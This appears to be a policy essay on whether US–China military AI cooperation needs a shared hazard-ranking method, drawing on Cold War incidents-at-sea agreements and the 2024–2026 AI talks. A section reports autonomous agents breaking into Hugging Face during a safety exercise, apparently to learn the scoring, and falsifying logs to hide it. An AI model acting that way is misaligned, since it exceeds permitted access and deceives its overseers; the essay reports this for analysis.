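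Military AI changes quickly enough that a ranking method can look much less one-sided over a decade than it does today. If Country A owns eight of the ten AI-enabled systems now in service, a ranking by maturity would direct 80% of the first rules at A. But if the two countries each put another 20 systems into service over the next decade, A will own 28 of 50, or 56%.

One of the better arguments for Sisson's order of work is that governments may accept a method more readily than a ranking. A ranking of today's hazards shows each government what it stands to lose. Governments are less certain how a method will affect them, because it also applies to systems that nobody has built yet.

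Uncertainty can also weaken the incentive to hold out. In the 30-year example, Country A always gained six points a year from its own method and four from B's. Suppose instead that A expects this difference to last only three years, and to gain five points a year from either method after that. Accepting B's method now is worth 147 points to A. Holding out is better only if B gives in within a year, as in the three-year agreement. A durable method therefore gives governments a reason to hold out for long only if they think they know who will benefit from it for a long time.

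Unfortunately, the two countries may think they know which of them a maturity ranking would restrict more. Both are investing heavily to stay ahead, and winning the race is an openly stated goal of American policy. If each expects to have more systems in service than the other, each will expect the ranking to restrict it more, and both may reject the method even though they can't both be right.

Negotiators can also see how the method would affect their own states as soon as they apply it to systems they know. They could postpone this by applying the method only to systems that enter service after a certain date. That would probably make agreement easier, but it would exclude the targeting software that militaries already use, which a ranking by maturity would otherwise cover first.

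### Leaving the method to experts

Governments that cannot agree on a method could ask experts to choose one. The political scientist Peter Haas studied "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and whose expertise governments recognise. One of his cases was the damage that industrial chemicals called CFCs did to the ozone layer. Young notes that the scientific case against CFCs gained influence in West Germany during the negotiations, which weakened the country's common position with Britain and France and helped the United States prevail.

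Emanuel Adler argued that, during the Cold War, American scientists and strategists developed much of the theory of arms control before their government adopted it, and that some of their ideas then reached Soviet experts and officials. Qi wants Chinese and American researchers to play a similar role for military AI by building a shared body of knowledge. He says that unofficial dialogues have already affected policy, but bureaucratic barriers still keep many of their findings out of military decisions.

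Experts can help states agree on a method because a minister loses less face by accepting a scientific panel's method than a rival's. They may also settle on a method before anyone knows which state it favours. But nobody has a record of AI-powered crises to study, whereas the ozone scientists could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. Governments can also choose experts who share their views. Young acknowledges that interested parties try to control ideas but thinks ideas often have an influence of their own.

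Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), has proposed giving scientists a narrower task. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports that Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. He wanted the United States and China to discuss it because he considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now.

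If the two governments used thresholds, they would not need a complete ranking, only a decision on whether a system had crossed a line. A threshold could specify, for example, how reliably software must recognise civilian ships before a navy may connect it to a weapon. The scientists could design the test and estimate the error rate, but they could not decide on scientific grounds how many mistaken attacks are acceptable. A state whose software was about to fail the test would therefore have a strong reason to dispute the threshold.

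### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations already has a panel of experts on AI, but governments confined its work to the non-military domain in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They also asked for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts could not tell governments what to regulate first even if they were allowed to study weapons.

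The exclusion of military AI grew stronger during the negotiations. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement on digital cooperation. The third draft, dated 24 June, put military AI outside the scope of the resolution itself. By 17 July, the fourth draft had extended the exclusion to everything the panel does. The drafts do not show who asked for these changes, but they suggest that states were bargaining over what the experts could examine before anyone had chosen the experts.

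The choice of members was contentious too. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025 and that more than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected to the selection process and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine abstained because one member was Russian. The panel has two American and two Chinese members.

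The panel's first report, in July 2026, did not address military applications, according to Mila, the research institute founded by panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio. It also made no policy recommendations, to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. The panel can still do some work that matters for security. SIPRI counts it among the efforts to understand how civilian AI affects international peace, so it could presumably study how well a commercial model hacks into computer networks.

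The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the resolution that led to the Secretary-General's survey, has the opposite gap because it does not cover civilian AI. A language model that a company sells to the public and an army uses to rank targets therefore falls only partly under each of the UN's civilian and military processes. To get scientific advice on ranking military hazards, governments would have to widen the existing panel's mandate or create another panel. The United States would probably oppose both, since it voted against appointing the members of the existing panel even though that panel deals only with civilian AI.

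## What rivals have agreed without a shared ranking

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements to stop accidents and misunderstandings from leading to war, although they had no scientific panel to rank military dangers and no ranking method of their own. The United States and China later made weaker agreements. Sisson's Brookings paper counts confidence-building measures as governance, so these agreements can test the strong reading of her claim, which is that rivals will not cooperate until they agree on how to rank hazards.

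| Agreement | What prompted it | What the two sides promised |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis | A direct link between the capitals |
| US–Soviet agreement on accidental nuclear war, 1971 | A shared fear of accidental launches | Safeguards, and immediate warning of dangerous accidents |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and near misses between their navies | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet, with yearly reviews |
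| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | A proposal by two US senators | Permanent offices for exchanging notices of missile launches |
| US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Tense naval encounters in the mid-1990s | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| US–China memoranda, 2014 | A Chinese proposal, followed by more close encounters | Voluntary notice of major military activities, and rules for encounters |
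| US–China cyber commitment, 2015 | American complaints about stolen trade secrets | No state support for stealing secrets to help companies |

As far as the public record shows, the two sides did not agree on a way to rank dangers before any of these.

### Nuclear accidents and false alarms

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent messages home to a telegraph runner. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled praying that the runner wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. Eight months after the crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to install a direct link. *Build cooperation cycles, not security spirals* (Ashford 2021) traces confidence-building measures to the Berlin and Cuban crises and notes that they began with small steps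 like this one.

Neither government had to decide which hazard the link was for, since it would help in almost any crisis. The Watch reports that in 1967 the United States used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have misread as hostile. Leaders used it again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and a successor to the link still connects the two capitals. The arrangement has lasted more than sixty years without a ranking method, although it costs both sides very little to keep.

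The 1971 agreement dealt with hazards much closer to those on Sisson's list. It came out of the talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, where the delegations could agree on how to handle accidents sooner than on missile numbers. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to warn the other at once of any accident with those weapons, unidentified object on its warning systems or interference with those systems that might lead to nuclear war.

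The promise about warning systems seems to have had little effect. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, but the outside world learned about it only in the 1990s. Each government decided for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report. A government could just as easily keep quiet about an error in AI-enabled warning software.

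The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, and their staff began by exchanging the missile launch notices that earlier agreements required. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to use the centres for messages about cyber incidents too. They could add this new hazard without ranking it against the old ones.

### The collisions before the Incidents at Sea Agreement

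On 10 May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* was trying to keep a Soviet destroyer away from an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan. One observer counted 14 approaches within 100 yards over two hours. The ships then collided and scraped against each other for about a minute. The next day *Walker* collided with another Soviet destroyer, which immediately signalled that the Americans had broken the international rules of the road at sea. Twenty minutes later *Walker* replied that the Soviet ship had broken Rule 21 of the same rules (Naval Historical Foundation, *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings*, 2016).

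According to the Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, the US Navy gave the wrong name for the first Soviet ship, even though the collision happened in daylight with a photographer on board.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Incidents became less frequent in late 1968 and 1969, then increased again around a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels. On 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer crossed in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* to disrupt its flights. The carrier hit the destroyer, and two Soviet sailors died. The Soviet Union accepted the invitation to talks the next day.

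The timing suggests the collision prompted the decision, but the Soviet navy had other reasons to want rules. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, identify three motives on both sides: fear of escalation, the growing similarity of the two countries' surveillance operations, and better political relations. They consider fear of escalation probably the most important. By then Soviet ships were spying off American coasts, where they were as vulnerable to harassment as American ships were near the Soviet Union. A Soviet interpreter also said privately that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to operate so close to American ships.

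### How the navies decided what to cover

The American government prepared by studying the problem alone. In February 1971, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) gave officials 17 days to outline the issues, compare possible American proposals, estimate the Soviet position and write a negotiating plan. The assignment did not include seeking a common method with the Soviet side.

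When the two delegations met in Moscow that October, the Soviet side wanted to discuss encounters between aircraft, but the American delegation had no authority to do so. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, reported Warner's view that the first round succeeded partly because the Soviet delegation was willing to defer these issues. Warner expected the Soviets to want something in return at the next round.

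They also disagreed about whether to set a minimum distance between ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed distance, while the United States wanted only general rules of conduct. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because the Soviet Union gave way on condition that the two sides could return to the question. They still had not settled it 45 years later.

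The delegations therefore shared neither a method nor an order of priorities. They agreed on the rules both could accept and postponed the rest. The negotiations took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs holding practical discussions away from political attention.

The agreement, signed in May 1972, told crews how to behave. The Federation of American Scientists lists its main requirements:

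- Ships must take steps to avoid collisions and must not interfere with the other side's formations.
- Surveillance ships must stay at a safe distance from the ships they watch.
- Ships must use recognised signals when they manoeuvre near each other.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on the other side, and ships must not shine lights on the other's bridge.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

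Naval attachés would exchange information about incidents, and the two sides would meet every year. Neither navy gave up a ship or stopped spying on the other. They didn't need inspectors, because a crew could see for itself whether another ship had crossed its path.

### Fifty years of reviews

The navies had signed the agreement without needing to trust each other, but the first review, in Washington in 1973, helped to build trust. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, the American leader, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Weinel never understood why he said this. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016), Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The two delegations then agreed to protect merchant ships from simulated attacks as well.

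In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving its ship *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that a Pentagon legal adviser talked them out of it by arguing that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new agreement, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but they skipped the lavish social events.

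The agreement faced a harder test after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the interference stopped. An American admiral found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the next review.

The number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Better relations could explain some of the early decline, and incidents had dipped even before the agreement. But in 1985, after several years of bad relations, Navy Secretary John Lehman described incidents as far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He also gave more direct evidence that the agreement helped. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans also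 changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained.

Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The record since then is mixed. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped American warships in Black Sea territorial waters, which the 1972 agreement did not cover. The two governments then negotiated a separate text on passage through such waters. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots.

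The yearly reviews have sometimes lapsed for several years. The two countries cancelled the 2020 review because of the pandemic (Space War, *US, Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*), but officers met again in Moscow in May 2021. High-level contact between the two militaries stopped that autumn and resumed only in February 2026 (CBS News, *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication*). Neither country had withdrawn from the agreement by its fiftieth anniversary, three months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

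### Weaker agreements between the United States and China

In 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which borrowed the regular meetings of the Incidents at Sea Agreement but not its detailed rules. Redden and Saunders found that the United States mainly wanted procedures for when ships and aircraft meet, while China wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

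In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the Chinese pilot died. The two countries suspended military contacts for more than a year. In 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the American survey ship *Impeccable* 75 miles south of Hainan.

Redden and Saunders do not think vague rules were the main cause, because other international rules already covered how to avoid collisions. China considered American surveillance near its coast illegal and used the danger of an accident to discourage it. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but more about national security. A shared ranking of naval hazards would have helped little here, because the risk of a collision was part of China's strategy.

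*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* adds that the Soviet navy operated around the world, whereas China's conduct was most troubling in its near seas, so surveillance was less reciprocal than it had been between the superpowers. Redden and Saunders thought China's incentives might change within 10 to 15 years (between 2022 and 2027) as its navy and overseas interests grew.

The 2014 memoranda supplied some of the missing detail. One memorandum set out rules of behaviour for encounters, and the two governments extended it to air-to-air encounters in 2015. But Doshi (2020) judged the memoranda and the 1998 agreement less binding, detailed, operational and effective than the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

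China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Washington Times (2024) reports that during the following year the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of many risky encounters with American and allied aircraft. The suspension cannot be the only cause of these encounters, because the Pentagon dated their increase to the autumn of 2021.

The meetings resumed in Honolulu in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes the latest meeting, in Shanghai in November 2026, where officers reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027. The two militaries' crisis communication group had met in Washington earlier that month.

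In 1980, the United States attended a safety review despite an invasion and eight alleged violations, because it treated the review as the way to deal with violations. China, by contrast, cancelled safety meetings over a political dispute and left the defence telephone link unused. Washington has also used military contacts to show displeasure, as when Congress restricted cooperation with Russia's military after Russia seized Crimea. IAPS concludes that US–China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. A ranking method might help narrow the scope.

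The 2015 cyber commitment between the United States and China began as an American grievance. U.S. prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets, and the White House was preparing sanctions. Xi Jinping and Barack Obama then promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft to benefit companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, even though the United States had just discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people.

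The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions in 2016, but the fall had begun before China made the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) cites the promise as an example of Beijing's poor record of compliance. A cybercrime hotline followed in 2016, according to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, but it could not give China a reason to want the rule.

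### How far the record counts against Sisson

Rivals have repeatedly cooperated without an agreed ranking method, so the strong reading is false. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also counts against Sisson's claim about durability, because two hostile navies kept it for fifty years and changed their behaviour in response to its reviews.

Governments usually chose to address a hazard because an incident had just occurred or both sides saw the same danger. The agreements held best when both conditions applied. A frightening incident was not enough without a common interest. The 2001 collision, for example, did not persuade China to tolerate American surveillance. Preparation also mattered. Washington had been offering talks for more than two years when Moscow became interested in naval safety.

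A defender of Sisson could reply that these hazards were few, visible and familiar. Captains knew which manoeuvres were dangerous, and both navies accepted the same rules of the road. When *Walker* and the Soviet destroyer collided, each side blamed the other but appealed to the same rules. Militaries have no comparable rules for AI, and its hazards are numerous, new and often hidden inside software. This is a good reason to expect AI agreements to be harder to reach, but not to assume that they must all wait for a ranking method.

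The defender has a better argument about which hazards governments overlook. Suppose naval encounters go wrong five times a year and kill two people each time, while a false missile alarm occurs once in 20 years and has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that kills ten million. The encounters would cause ten expected deaths a year and the false alarms 500. But the most recent incident would be a naval encounter about 99% of the time, so governments that always respond to the latest incident would nearly always choose the smaller risk.

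Something like this may have happened at sea. The 1972 agreement covered incidents "on and over" the high seas and largely left out submarines that followed each other underwater, out of sight of the public and press. In March 1993, an American submarine collided with a Russian one in the Barents Sea. The Russian submarine was built to carry nuclear missiles, so the collision was arguably more dangerous than two destroyers scraping hulls. Still, a shared ranking might not have changed the agreement, because both navies wanted to keep their submarine operations secret.

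The weak reading is that a shared method makes cooperation last longer and directs it at the right hazards. None of the cases directly supports this, because none of them had such a method. The 1998 agreement comes closest, since the two sides never settled what their meetings were for, and the meetings achieved less. But China's opposition to surveillance explains much of that failure. The gaps in the 1972 and 2015 agreements are also consistent with the weak reading, although the governments knowingly left out submarines and espionage.

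Nuclear arms control suggests that technical agreement does not guarantee a lasting arrangement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had detailed common rules for counting warheads and launchers, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up. The comparison is only suggestive, because counting rules are not a ranking method and limits on weapons constrain states more than a hotline does.

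### What carries over to AI

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The measures would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody would verify or enforce them. They are meant to make each side less opaque to the other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan thinks the Cold War offers some guidance on their prospects, but that both the politics and the technology bring new difficulties and opportunities.

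On this view, the United States and China can cooperate while still competing. The Incidents at Sea Agreement similarly let the US and Soviet navies keep collecting intelligence but made doing so safer. Lonergan finds that the United States and China are also rivals with shared concerns, especially about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But China also sees AI as a threat to its regime and ruling party, a concern that the United States is unlikely to put on a joint list.

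Rules about visible behaviour should carry over best to military AI. CNAS raises the possibility of a collision between the two countries' autonomous drone ships. A rule against crossing another ship's path can apply whether a captain or a computer is steering. The signalling rules would need more work, because an uncrewed ship would have to recognise and answer warnings. IAPS recommends adapting the existing maritime meetings and defence channels to military AI in the physical world, which would let officers begin with procedures they already know.

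Cyber operations are a poorer fit. *Walker* and the Soviet destroyer manoeuvred for two hours before they touched, but leaders might have only minutes to judge an AI-enabled intrusion into a nuclear command network, and might be unable to tell whether it was ordered or caused by a malfunction. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports Sisson's proposal that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. The two governments could adopt that rule before they agree on any ranking, though neither could easily check that the other was following it.

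Perry World House sees more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either field. The danger there is shared, which also helped in 1971. Governments should not need a disaster to get started, but the Cold War suggests they might. China Focus' *Finding Firmer Ground* observes that substantive efforts to reduce nuclear risks took hold only after the Cuban missile crisis.

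The yearly review may be the most useful part of the Incidents at Sea Agreement to copy. The two navies never agreed on a general ranking of hazards, but each side used the reviews to raise the practices that kept causing trouble, which helped them choose what to discuss next. Two governments could do the same with AI incidents and work out a more formal ranking method as they gained experience. The reviews would still miss errors that neither side was willing to report.

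## The US–China talks of 2024 to 2026 as a test

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024, let them lapse and resumed them in 2026. They have since announced several agreements but no ranking method, so the talks give some idea of how much two rivals can agree on without one.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society reports that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) noted that a Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round. The dialogue did not continue under the next American administration.

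In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the talks of autumn 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It outlasted the Geneva channel, probably because it needed no staff or meetings. It also covered a single decision that both governments already wanted to keep under human control, so they did not have to compare it with anything else.

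President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed this on 19 May, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks planned for September as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI.

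This time, economic officials led the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry counted the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The arrangement gives AI a place in regular, high-level meetings, but a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks.

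Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It mentions the memorandum separately from the AI channel.

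Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

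### Comparing the readouts

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive"; open channels help to manage competition responsibly | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; both sides should carry out what their leaders agreed |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents"; AI must stay under human control |
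| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI; the two countries will set joint guardrails | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

The descriptions of the Geneva talks come from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They differ in emphasis and include almost nothing about what was discussed.

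The September texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence". This difference did no harm because both governments meant the same technology. They could not leave a similar difference over the word "incident", because each would have to know which events the other expected to hear about.

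The Shenzhen accounts differ more. Xi's remarks, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), cover human control of AI in general and do not mention military decisions. They are consistent with Bessent's description but don't confirm it.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker. If a president ordered an air campaign, software could then choose every target without breaking the rule. In the hypothetical case of the survey ship, a drone that fired by itself would break the first version but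 arguably not the second, because a single missile is not a major operation.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help the two governments choose between Bessent's versions, even if nobody counted them to produce a ranking.

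### The session due in November

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have been the next session of the AI dialogue, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that session as scheduled for November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had been discussing the agenda and participants. It is unconfirmed whether they met that day or what they covered.

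Both sides had indicated what they wanted to discuss. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 put the classification and grading of risks first in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It argued that the two sides cannot coordinate if they define "major risk" differently, so they must first agree on what counts as one and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. This is close to the strong reading of Sisson's claim, with a graded definition in place of a ranking method. The account does not speak for either negotiating team, although it cites a person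 involved on the Chinese side.

It then discussed a reporting procedure, including which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It argued that without reports there would be no record of cases, and nobody could learn how the risks develop. But governments need a definition of major risk before they can report incidents, and they need reports to define it well. They could adopt a rough definition, use it for a year and then revise it based on the cases it caught and missed.

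### Why an incident channel needs a partial ranking

An incident threshold is the level of harm or danger at which one state must notify another. Setting one ranks every event that a state must report above every event it may keep to itself, but leaves the order within each group open. If three of six possible events meet the threshold, nine of the 15 possible pairs are ranked.

The governments therefore have less to agree on than they would with a full ranking, but a shared order would still make the choice easier. There are 64 ways to divide six events into those that states must report and those they need not. If the governments agreed on the order of the six, they would only have to decide where to draw the line, which leaves seven possibilities. For the thirty hazards that come from Sisson's headings, there are about a billion possible divisions without an agreed order and 31 with one.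 Negotiators would dismiss most of the billion at once, but they could easily spend months on the rest.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The experts VOA interviewed suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Sisson wanted both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

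None of the three was drafting a rule, but treating their answers as rules shows how much the choice matters. All the events in the table are hypothetical except the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Critical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Report | Probably not | No |
| An American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report | Perhaps |
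| An agent enters a nuclear command network and damages nothing | Report | No | Report |
| A drone mistakes a survey ship for a warship and kills nine people | No | Report | No |
| AI warning software reports a missile launch, and officers reject it | No | No | Report |
| A drone mislabels a ship, and an officer notices | No | No | No |

Each criterion leaves out something another government would badly want to know about. A rule based on harm would exclude the false missile warning, which might be the most dangerous event in the table, and one based on unauthorised access would exclude both drones.

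The two governments could report incidents to each other without agreeing on a ranking. They could report any event that meets at least one of the three criteria, or each could list what it wants to hear about and the other could follow that list. But a government that lists the incidents it most fears tells its rival where it feels vulnerable, and each side would probably ask for more than it was willing to report itself.

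A broad rule could also produce too many messages. Suppose that AI agents gain unauthorised access to something in the two countries 1,000 times a year, that 20 of these cases cross the border, and that one looks like an attack. If the governments report every case, they will exchange almost three messages a day, and the officials who receive them may stop reading carefully. If they report only the cases that cross the border, they will exchange 20 a year. They could report only the one that looks like an attack, but officials in the country responsible would then have to guess how it looks to the other side.

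### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the exercise was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

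Nobody had ordered an attack, but a foreign government might have found that hard to believe. Suppose the agents had entered the network of a Chinese power company instead. Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from American servers, along with false records that appeared to cover them up. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it is unclear how, in such a case, either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

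A call through the incident channel might help, but it could come late. OpenAI would have to notice the intrusion and tell the American government, which would have to decide that the intrusion met the threshold. If each of the three steps took six hours, Beijing would hear after 18 hours. Triolo thought that before the channel could work, both governments would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff assigned to the channel.

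The first report could also be wrong. If American officials relied on the falsified logs, they might tell Beijing that the agents had entered two systems when they had entered 40. Chinese investigators who found the other 38 could reasonably conclude that Washington was lying. An early report would therefore be safer if it included how confident the officials are in each statement.

The intrusion resembles a military case in the ways most likely to cause misunderstanding. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it was accidental or ordered, the agents acted without waiting for people, and the agents' records were unreliable. If a military cyber tool had behaved the same way, the cause would probably count as an unidentifiable model error or an accidental disruption under Sisson's model.

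The differences mostly make a military case harder. OpenAI is a private company, so the American government could plausibly deny involvement, but a navy cannot distance itself from its own drone. An outside organisation was able to investigate OpenAI's agents and publish the results, which a military would be very unlikely to allow for a secret system. Nobody expected Hugging Face to retaliate with force, as a state might.

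The September texts also do not specify whether the AI channel or the planned memorandum between the two militaries would cover failures of military systems. Global Times reports that the militaries' crisis communication group met in early November and discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but the report does not mention AI. If a military drone sank a survey ship, US Treasury officials might leave it to the Pentagon to make contact, while Chinese economic officials waited in vain for a message from the Treasury.

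Sisson divided the incidents the channel might cover into two groups, accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The Hugging Face intrusion belongs in the first group. A drone that fails on patrol fits neither, although her 2025 paper lists technical failures of military systems among the initiators. She may have been thinking of a mainly civilian channel. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so for deliberate attacks the channel would be useful mainly for denying responsibility or warning about criminals and other third parties.

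### Proposals for a shared scale

Experts have offered the two governments several tools for comparing or reporting incidents, and only some of them produce a ranking.

| Proposal | Type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl's classification by risk, volume and time | Vocabulary that could supply a ranking method | Which of the three measures decides the order |
| Liu Chong's graded response levels | Coarse ranking method | How to assign an incident to a level |
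| Sun's risk tiers | Outline of a ranking method | The criteria for each tier |
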